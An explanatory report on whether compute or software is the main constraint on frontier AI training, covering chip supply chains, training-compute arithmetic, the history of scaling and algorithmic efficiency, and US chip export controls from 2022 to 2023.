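# Whether Software or Compute Is the Real Bottleneck in Frontier AI Training

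## What a frontier training run needs, and what "bottleneck" means

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. Training one requires compute, the computing work that specialised chips do over weeks or months. It also requires software in a broad sense: programs to run the chips, training methods, data, and sometimes the weights of a model someone else has trained. Engineers, companies and governments disagree about which of these holds developers back. This became a question of national policy in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Supporters of the restrictions argue that chips are the only input a government can keep from a rival for long, because software and weights are easy to copy. Critics reply that better software, freely downloadable models and Chinese-made chips make the restrictions less effective over time.

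The two sides often mean different things by "bottleneck". The differences are easier to see after following a training run from the hardware up.

### From the chip to the weights

The lowest layer is the AI chip, a processor that does very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia is the leading designer, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, Nvidia chips made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Most of these companies don't manufacture the chips they design. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest features onto silicon. Huawei's Ascend chips come from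 a separate manufacturing chain because US controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor and consists of stacked memory dies that supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. It is the most expensive component of an AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it, and production is hard to increase quickly. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many memory wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary working memory, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

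One chip would need centuries to train a frontier model, so developers join thousands of them into a cluster. Some chips hold different parts of the model, while others hold copies of the same part and process different text. The chips have to exchange results at every step, and a slow link leaves costly processors idle. Nvidia also sells these links, including InfiniBand, a fast network between servers. The choice of machines within a building affects speed as well. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), network congestion can make a job on a 512-chip cluster run two to three times slower when its machines are assigned at random.

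The companies that train models often do not own the clusters. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

Software starts with the kernel, a low-level program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, efficiently on a particular kind of chip. CUDA is the software that runs kernels on Nvidia's chips, and CANN does the same on Huawei's. Chipmakers write many of the kernels themselves. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) reports training speedups of as much as 1.71 times on the same hardware, Aurora, a supercomputer with Intel chips. The speedups came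 from custom kernels and a better way of dividing the work of updating the model among the chips.

Most AI researchers never write a kernel. They describe the model in a framework, usually PyTorch, which Meta's researchers first released and anyone can download for free. PyTorch calls the right kernels and does the calculus that training requires. Other libraries spread the job over a cluster. For example, the US company Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips with a modified version of TorchTitan, a public library built on PyTorch, and kernels from the public Liger project. The free software still took work to use. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes engineers searching through nightly builds of a package for one that suited their setup. They also kept spare machines ready, because they expected new hardware to fail often, and set an alarm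 for when three minutes passed without a completed training step.

The training method is the procedure that all this machinery carries out. In pretraining, the model takes in a batch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. The software then calculates how to change each of the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, to improve the predictions slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Post-training follows, and now often includes a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the parameters to make successful behavior more likely. Universities and companies publish many of these methods, but the leading laboratories keep much of what they do secret.

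Training data comes from many sources. For its A.X K2 model, the Korean company SK Telecom combined English web text, mainly from a collection published by Nvidia, with its own crawl of the Korean web, program code, books and synthetic text, some of which other developers' open models had generated. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this mix and explains in unusual detail how the company fitted the run to its hardware. A training run produces model weights, which are the final values of the model's parameters. SK Telecom put the weights online, which makes A.X K2 an open-weight model that anyone may download, run and adapt.

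### How much compute a run uses, and how much a cluster supplies

Analysts estimate the arithmetic in a pretraining run with a short formula:

Training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The 6 is 2 times 3. To make predictions, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. Calculating the corrections takes about twice as many operations as making the predictions, so the two together take about three times as many as predicting alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds a term for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. This term grows with the length of the text, and people usually leave it out of rough estimates.

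The word "active" matters because most large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits much of the network into many sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters but uses 33 billion for any one token. It was pretrained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Beam, the first open-weight model from the company Reflection, has 23.4 billion active parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). For Beam, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

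That figure leaves out Beam's reinforcement learning, which used about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks and produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks. The chips spent much of that time generating the attempts, work that the pretraining formula does not cover.

On the supply side the sum is:

Compute supplied (FLOP) = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run turns into useful work, and it is lower than most newcomers expect. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a paper on Turkish legal models, reports reaching about 20% of that on a European supercomputer with fast InfiniBand links and Nvidia's own training software. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming for more than 40%.

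This example combines the two formulas using round numbers. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, close to that of an H100.

| | Chips | Utilisation | Useful FLOP per second | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 20% | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 35 days |
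| Twice the chips | 20,000 | 20% | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 17 days |
| Twice the utilisation | 10,000 | 40% | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 17 days |

Doubling utilisation increases a training run's effective compute as much as doubling the number of chips. For a cluster of 10,000 H100s, it would have saved $340 million in chips alone at the release price of $34,000 each.

The equivalence has limits. Utilisation cannot pass 100%, so a developer already at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 by raising it. The number of chips has no such ceiling, but adding chips tends to lower utilisation because more of them have to wait for one another. Vooturi and colleagues kept that loss small on Aurora, retaining around 90% of the ideal speed-up when they went from 384 processor units to 12,288.

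Model design also affects utilisation. In 100 matched comparisons in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), average utilisation fell from 35.7% for models with a single expert to 22.0% for those with 32, and the typical 32-expert run took 1.69 times as many chip-hours. A design that needs fewer FLOP can therefore still need more chip-hours. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) accounts for this by dividing a run's FLOP by its utilisation, which gives the hardware capacity the run uses. In tests on a 64-chip cluster, this correction changed how the model designs compared.

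Software affects the compute budget in two ways. Better kernels and cluster management raise utilisation, so the same chips supply more useful compute. Better methods and data reduce the parameters and tokens needed to reach a given level of capability, so the developer needs less compute. Only the first kind of gain has a fixed limit, and treating the two as one leads to mistakes in arguments about "software".

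Historically, the number of chips, their speed and the length of training runs have all grown together. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributed about 40% of the growth in training compute to more chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to faster chips.

### Two ways of counting chips

Export rules need a number for the power of a single chip, and the US government uses total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines it as 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation. The bureau (BIS) is the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls. MacTOPS is the peak number of combined multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because manufacturers' data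 sheets count each such step as two operations, so anyone working from a data sheet can skip it and multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. For an H100:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Running the chip at 8 bits roughly doubles the operations and halves the bit length, so the result hardly changes. If different bit lengths give different values, BIS counts the highest. It also ignores the faster speeds that manufacturers quote for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the numbers. Under the 2025 text, a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to put a data-centre chip in the strictest category of control, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that.

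Researchers who count whole fleets prefer the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it relies on paper specifications. Neither the H100-equivalent nor TPP reflects memory speed, the links between chips or kernel quality, all of which strongly affect utilisation. Two fleets with equal scores can therefore differ considerably in what they can train.

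### Training a model and running it

Training takes a cluster because a single chip at 20% utilisation would need about 950 years to finish the run in the table. Using the finished model does not take a cluster, because generating text skips the corrections and takes only about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second therefore uses roughly 1% of one chip's peak speed.

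In practice, the number of chips a single copy of the model needs depends on memory, because all the parameters have to fit, including those of experts that are idle at any given moment. At one byte per parameter, A.X K2 takes up 688 gigabytes, which one server with eight recent chips can hold. SK Telecom planned to train the model on 512 chips for about 70 days.

Serving many users takes more compute because a company has to run many copies of the model at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. Over that year, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and serving users. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A chip shortage can therefore hurt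 a developer that has enough chips for one large run, because it can test fewer ideas or serve fewer paying customers.

### What limits progress, what a government can withhold, and for how long

While one developer's job occupies a cluster, nobody else can train on it, and when chip production is short, factory capacity used for one chip is unavailable for another. In March 2026, when sales of Nvidia's H200 to China stalled over regulatory uncertainty, Nvidia moved some of its capacity at TSMC to a newer chip that American companies had already ordered, according to CNAS. Code and weights don't have this limit, because a second copy of PyTorch or A.X K2 costs almost nothing to make and takes nothing away from the first. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) bases much of its case for compute as a point of control on this contrast. However,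 a laboratory can keep its best methods and weights secret, and the experience of engineers who have run a 10,000-chip job can't be copied like a file.

With this in hand, it is possible to separate three questions that people in the debate often run together.

One meaning of "bottleneck" is the input that limits progress at the frontier now. The terms in the supply formula multiply, so doubling any of them helps equally, and the formula alone can't identify the bottleneck. The bottleneck is the input whose next doubling is slowest or most expensive, and it has changed over time. CNAS names electricity for data centres as the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, and chip production in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "It goes back and forth." The bottleneck also varies between companies, and Microsoft was still naming energy as its main worry in late 2025.

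Much of this evidence comes from people who buy or sell chips and have commercial reasons to talk about shortages. Prices are stronger evidence, and renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, although newer chips normally make old ones cheaper. The Czech technology site Root.cz's report on SK Hynix's results, *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*, says the memory supplier expects demand to exceed supply until 2030 and has already committed more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 in long-term contracts.

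A.X K2 shows on a small scale how compute and software can both matter in a single run. SK Telecom had about 16.2 trillion tokens of text but trained on roughly half, because its chips and schedule allowed no more. The model still beat its predecessor, A.X K1, by more than 30 percentage points on some benchmarks, with about a fifth less pretraining compute by the formula above. The company credits better data selection, but it also changed the architecture and added many more examples of the kind of task that some benchmarks test, so the gain has no single cause.

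Whether a government can withhold an input is a separate question from whether that input is scarce. Electricity can be the tightest constraint on American data centres, but Washington has no means of withholding it from China. PyTorch is close to indispensable, but everyone already has it, so it limits hardly anyone and no government can take it back. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods from a short list of suppliers, most of them in the United States or allied countries. *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms make poor targets for controls, which leaves hardware. That argument is about what governments can control, so it would hold even if chips were plentiful and good training data were scarce.

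How long withholding chips keeps working depends on smuggling, rented access to chips abroad, how fast the target country builds its own, and how quickly software reduces the need for them. A newsletter post from Epoch AI estimates, with very wide uncertainty, that the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls severalfold each year.

How long export controls delay a country depends on how quickly better software reduces the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose controls hold a country to a tenth of the leader's compute, but its developers obtain the same software improvements as everyone else. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, they reach the leader's present level in about two years. At tenfold a year it takes one year, and at twofold a little over three. The leader will have advanced by then, and may still have ten times the compute. In the threefold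 case, someone who wants to deny a rival a particular capability would say the controls failed after two years, while someone who wants to preserve a lead could say they were working.

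## 2012 to 2021: training compute grows and software frameworks become public

In 2012, two graphics cards were enough to train a leading AI model. By 2020, the largest training runs used several hundred thousand times as much compute, and the software researchers use to build and train models had become free to download. Much of the later argument over export controls stems from these two developments.

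### Training compute grows 300,000-fold

The 2012 model was AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting its parameters, and the basic technique dates from the 1950s. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the annual ImageNet challenge. Hwang (2018) recounts in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that no entry in 2010 or 2011 had an error rate below 25%, and that AlexNet was the first to achieve one.

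Hwang considers hardware the most important factor. Large collections of labelled photographs were also new, but neural networks could not have used them without faster chips. Those chips were graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia had designed for computer games and which do many calculations in parallel. But AlexNet also depended on new software, because Krizhevsky had to write the kernels that ran it on two gaming GPUs.

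In *AI and compute* (2018), OpenAI estimated the compute used to train well-known AI systems since 2012. It estimated AlexNet's compute in two ways. Counting the operations in 90 passes through 1.2 million images gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Multiplying the speed of AlexNet's two graphics cards by five and a half days, at an assumed utilisation of 33%, gives almost the same figure. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program from Google's DeepMind that mastered the board game Go, used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

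Training compute doubled every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, the usual pace of improvement in chips, would have produced only a sevenfold increase over the same period. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Until about 2014, most of the runs used between one and eight GPUs. For the next two years the largest used 10 to 100, and adding more brought diminishing returns. Larger batches of examples and other new methods then made bigger clusters worthwhile, so better software caused some of the growth in compute.

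OpenAI chose well-known results that used a lot of compute, so the trend describes the largest training runs and is a poor guide to typical research. The appendix to its analysis lists influential work that used far less. For example, the Transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, took roughly 1/20,000 of AlphaGo Zero's compute.

The pace didn't last. Within two months, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would soon become unaffordable. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of May 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. It was one of the largest runs of its time, but it used only around twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had two and a half years earlier. Across a longer series of models, training compute doubled about every six months from 2012 to mid-2021, still much faster than chips improved.

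### From a historical lesson to a formula

In March 2019 Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers plan as if the compute available to them will stay the same. They therefore build human knowledge of the problem into their programs, which helps at first and then stops helping. Meanwhile compute becomes cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it overtake the specialised ones. His examples include chess, where a program relying on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Go, which followed the same pattern about 20 years later. Speech and image recognition also moved from hand-designed rules to learning.

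Sutton relied on cases he chose himself and offered no measurements. The two kinds of method he recommended, search and learning, are also software that somebody had to invent. He accepted that modern vision networks have convolution built in, a design that detects the same pattern anywhere in an image. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a critical reply, *A Better Lesson* (2019), within a week.

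The lesson also depends on available compute continuing to grow. Sutton noted that if compute were constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve. A developer cut off from new chips is much closer to that position, so his argument is a reason to expect it to put more effort into clever methods.

The following January, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned the relationship into a formula. They trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They then measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token. When the developer divides compute well between model size and data, the loss follows a power law:

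Loss ∝ (training compute)^−0.05

Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The returns were small but predictable across many orders of magnitude, so a developer could estimate what a larger run would achieve before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually but had seen no sign of this.

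"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also reported that the shape of the network had little effect. A short, wide network came within 3% of the loss of a deep, narrow one with a similar number of parameters. By the paper's formula, however, making up a 3% difference takes about 1.8 times as much compute. Because the exponent is so small, a modest improvement in method lowers loss as much as a lot more hardware would. The type of network had a clearer effect. The LSTM, an older design, matched the Transformer on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

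Kaplan and colleagues were wrong about how to divide additional compute between model size and data. They recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model five times larger on only twice as much data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla team found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, which let developers train better models with the compute they already had. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) revisits the disagreement.

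### The compute needed to match AlexNet falls 44-fold

OpenAI also produced the best early evidence for the importance of software. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, which was 79.1% when a model gets five guesses per picture. They trained newer networks until each one reached that accuracy, then multiplied the FLOP per image by the number of images processed.

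| Network | Year | Reduction in passes through the data | Reduction in compute per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

By 2019, training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took a 44th of the compute it had taken in 2012, a halving every 16 months. On the same two GPUs, that reduction would cut AlexNet's training time from five and a half days to about three hours. Google's GoogLeNet needed more compute per pass than AlexNet, but it needed so many fewer passes to reach the same accuracy that it used less compute in total.

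The 44-fold gain depends on how it is measured. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have cut the gain to 30-fold. Adjusting the newer networks' learning rates often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

Other choices made the estimate too low. Hernandez and Brown left out gains from better kernels, higher utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic. They also couldn't measure how much compute earlier methods would have needed to match AlexNet, and thought that new capabilities of this kind might represent a gain of 100-fold or more. The training compute needed for translation fell 61-fold in three years, a faster improvement than in image recognition, but they had data for only a few tasks.

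Over the same seven years, chips following Moore's Law would have become about 11 times more efficient, so software improved faster than chips. The largest runs grew mainly because developers used more chips. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute by the 25-fold software gain up to 2018, which gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in what they call effective compute. That is about 23 doublings, of which 18 came from more compute and fewer than five from better methods. Matching AlphaGo Zero required a great deal of hardware, although matching AlexNet soon required very little.

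The software gains were also available to almost anyone. Hernandez and Brown took most of their networks from the free examples that came with PyTorch and mostly used the suggested settings.

### Why companies gave their frameworks away

Google released TensorFlow, the framework its own researchers used, in November 2015. Facebook, now Meta, followed with PyTorch, which had an early version in 2016 and launched publicly in January 2017. Both had licences that let people use, change and share the code. Researchers came to prefer PyTorch partly because it ran a model line by line, like any other Python program, which made mistakes easier to find. In early versions of TensorFlow, users had to define the whole calculation before running it.

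Publishing code alongside papers became normal in the same years. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, began encouraging authors to submit their code. Another laboratory could then adopt a new method in days if it had enough chips.

*Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020), a CSET paper, lists several commercial reasons for companies to give away expensive software. Outside programmers improve the software for free, and new employees arrive already knowing how to use it. Giving it away also creates goodwill and helps sell other products. Google, for example, rents out computers on which customers run TensorFlow. Nvidia kept its CUDA software proprietary but let people download it for free, and earned its money on the chips.

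In September 2022 Meta transferred PyTorch to the new PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a US non-profit that looks after shared software projects. The PyTorch Foundation's first governing board included AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as well as Meta. The transfer let Meta's competitors rely on PyTorch without depending on Meta's goodwill.

### Published software and US export law

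The US government considered controls on AI software in November 2018, when the Commerce Department asked for comments on restricting "emerging technologies", including neural networks. Flynn argued against controls on general-purpose AI software because most of it was already public and its owners, who wanted it to spread, had no reason to help stop copying. Flynn also expected broad controls to drive researchers and investment away from the United States. Flynn considered narrow programs for surveillance or military use better targets because their makers already wanted to prevent copying.

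Existing law was also an obstacle, because the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, exclude published software in section 734.3(b)(3). Under BIS's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software counts as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". SLAC's *Publicly Available*, a guide from a US physics laboratory, explains that posting software on a website open to the public is enough. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, in an edition with amendments up to August 2026, has the same basic rule. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* lists separate exclusions for fundamental research, university teaching and published patents.

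PyTorch clearly meets this definition. It is less clear whether CUDA does, because Nvidia's licence limits redistribution, and free software is not always legally "published". The exemption does not cover a laboratory's secret training code, although whether that code needs an export licence depends on what it does and where it is going.

The government has made two exceptions to the rule for published software. One covers certain encryption programs, and the other, which BIS added in 2020, covers files that a machine can use to make a gun. AI frameworks fall under neither, but both exceptions show that the government can try to control something after it is online.

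### The encryption precedent

Encryption is the closest precedent for trying to restrict the spread of software. In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a munition. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters also printed PGP's source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a working program.

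Courts became a second obstacle. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his own encryption code. A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but later withdrew its decision to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government gave up most licensing of public encryption source code and asked publishers to send a notice instead. It kept some authority over encryption, and the 2001 rules quoted in COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001) still left controlled encryption software outside the general exclusion for public software.

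The comparison with encryption software holds up well for frameworks and published methods. They are equally easy to copy, many of the people who write them live outside the United States, and a ban on publishing source code would face the same constitutional challenge. The encryption rules did have some effect, since American firms spent years shipping browsers with weaker encryption to foreign customers. This suggests that controls on software work better when they apply to a business that sells a product and could lose its licence. That could apply to AI companies that keep their best methods and model weights secret.

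The comparison is weaker in one respect, because anyone with an ordinary computer could get the full benefit of PGP. PyTorch lets anyone write the code for a large model, but training that model still takes a cluster. Controlling hardware would have done little to limit the use of PGP, but in frontier AI it gives a government another way to limit what people can do with free software.

### The first arguments for governing chips

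In 2018, before the scaling laws, Hwang argued that hardware comes from fewer places than software and data and is easier to monitor and regulate. Hwang also expected compute to become more important as researchers learned to substitute it for data. For example, a program that plays against itself or trains in a simulation generates its own examples but uses more computing. Hwang discussed policies including export controls and support for domestic chipmaking.

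Hwang warned that this advantage might not last. Methods that learn from fewer examples, or reuse what a model has learned elsewhere, could reduce the need for compute. Worries about access to hardware could speed up research on these methods. Critics of chip controls later made the same point.

Ben Buchanan, then at CSET, brought the argument to a wider policy audience in *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* (2020), an essay in Foreign Affairs. He described AI as a triad of data, algorithms and compute, as he also did that year in a CSET paper, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. China was doing well in data and algorithms, he wrote, but it imported 84% of its chips. Companies in Japan, the Netherlands and the United States held more than 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment. Buchanan pointed out that GPT-3's data and algorithm would have been useless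 without enough compute. But the compute would have been equally useless without the data and algorithm, so the case for targeting chips rests mainly on who controls their supply.

Buchanan wrote that Chinese chipmakers might grow stronger without Western competition, so limiting chipmaking equipment looked more promising than limiting chips. Flynn went further and called broader controls on AI chips counterproductive unless stricter controls on equipment came first. The example was Sunway TaihuLight, the world's fastest supercomputer for two years, which China built with its own processors after US controls blocked sales of Intel's. It showed that blocking chip sales to China could create demand for Chinese chips, although building one supercomputer is a much smaller test than supplying a whole AI industry.

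In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, from late 2025, Buchanan called the 2020 scaling-law paper probably the strongest technical signal of the period and cited GPT-3 as further evidence. He joined the White House in 2021, and he and a small group of officials who shared his view of compute spent the next two years getting export controls in place.

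## 2022 to 2024: the United States restricts chips, and researchers make the case for compute

On 7 October 2022, the United States announced that companies would need licences to sell China the fastest AI chips, computers that contain them and some of the machines that make them. The controls on machines took effect that day, and those on chips and computers two weeks later. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls by writing that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also objected to China's use of AI to monitor its own citizens.

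The controls also applied to civilian buyers. BIS said China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between commercial research and the defence industry, made it harder to tell which goods would end up in weapons programmes. BIS would deny most export licence applications by default. Because factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, BIS also used a "foreign direct product rule" to claim authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, software or tools.

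### The 2022 thresholds and Nvidia's answer to them

A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions at once:

Trillions of operations per second × bit length ≥ 4,800

Link speed to other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

The first threshold uses the measure that BIS later renamed TPP, and a chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second meets it exactly. The second counts all data traffic into and out of the chip, except traffic with its own memory. Both thresholds were close to the specifications of the A100, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100.

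EIS's *Nvidia shipping replacement GPU to China after US ban* (2022) quotes the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as explaining that the link condition narrowed the rule to chips for large clusters. A graphics card for games may calculate quickly, but it doesn't need to exchange results with thousands of others.

But a chip that met only one condition needed no licence, and Nvidia had time to prepare because the government had told it in August 2022 that the A100 and H100 would need licences. That put $400 million of quarterly sales to China at risk, according to Fortune (2023). By November, Chinese sellers were advertising a replacement, the A800. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) describes it as the first reported attempt by an American company to make an advanced processor for China that complied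 with the new rules. Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls* reports that the main difference was the link speed, which Nvidia had cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second.

The H800, a version of the H100, followed in 2023. Data Center Dynamics reported that its links ran at about half the H100's speed and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it. Nvidia declined to give the exact differences at the time, but the H800's link speed turned out to be 400 gigabytes per second.

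| Chip | Operations × bit length | Link speed (GB per second) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

The slower links did less harm than readers might expect from the table. They connected chips within a server, and the network between servers was unchanged. Suppose a training run spends a fifth of its time waiting for data to cross those links. If the links run at half the speed, each step takes 20% longer and utilisation falls by a sixth. Engineers can recover some of that loss by rearranging the work so that the chips calculate while data is in transit. Chinese developers could therefore use better software to partly make up for the limit on link speed. A limit on operations per second would have been harder to work around, because software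 can't raise a chip's peak speed.

### Performance density

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that chips not covered by the 2022 rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it covered. Its revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped link speed as a criterion, as the National Law Review noted. The strictest control now applied to any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, a threshold that both the A800 and the H800 exceeded.

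Without a further test, designers could have divided a powerful chip into several weaker ones. BIS therefore added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only the parts of the chip made with advanced, three-dimensional transistors. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19. If Nvidia cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 limit. But each would still have a density of 19 and so would still need a licence. To avoid that, Nvidia would have to cut the design into ten, which would take each chip below a minimum TPP of 1,600 but leave a buyer with ten times as many chips to connect.

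| TPP | Performance density | Treatment of data-centre chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which had 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which had 25 days to object |

According to Export Compliance Daily, officials expected the density test, together with the older performance threshold, to cover the A800 and H800. Given the chips' specifications, removing the link condition was enough to cover both, and the density test mattered more for chips not yet designed. BIS also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries and to Chinese-owned companies abroad, after reports that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using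 them in data centres outside China.

Nvidia again designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit within the new limits. It had a TPP of about 2,370 and a performance density of 2.9, just outside every row of the table. The H20 was much slower than the H100 at arithmetic, which made it a poor substitute for training, but it had faster memory, which neither TPP nor performance density measures.

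### Chipmaking machines and memory

Restricting chips has limited value if the buyer can make its own, so the 2022 rule also covered manufacturing. It required licences for specified machines, and for anything else under US export rules, even ordinary parts, if the seller knew it was going to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. "Advanced" meant processors at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better, working memory at 18 nanometres or better, and flash storage with at least 128 layers. American citizens and permanent residents needed a licence to help such a factory, even if the equipment they worked on was entirely foreign.

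Kendler (2022), the Commerce Department official in charge of export administration, told companies that the listed machines were essential tools made only in the United States. Listing only US-made machines reduced the risk that foreign competitors would take over the sales, but China could still buy other important machines from the Netherlands and Japan. Both countries introduced their own controls in 2023, and BIS added more machines to its list that October. According to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), BIS said that, with limited exceptions, factories use the added machines only for processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better.

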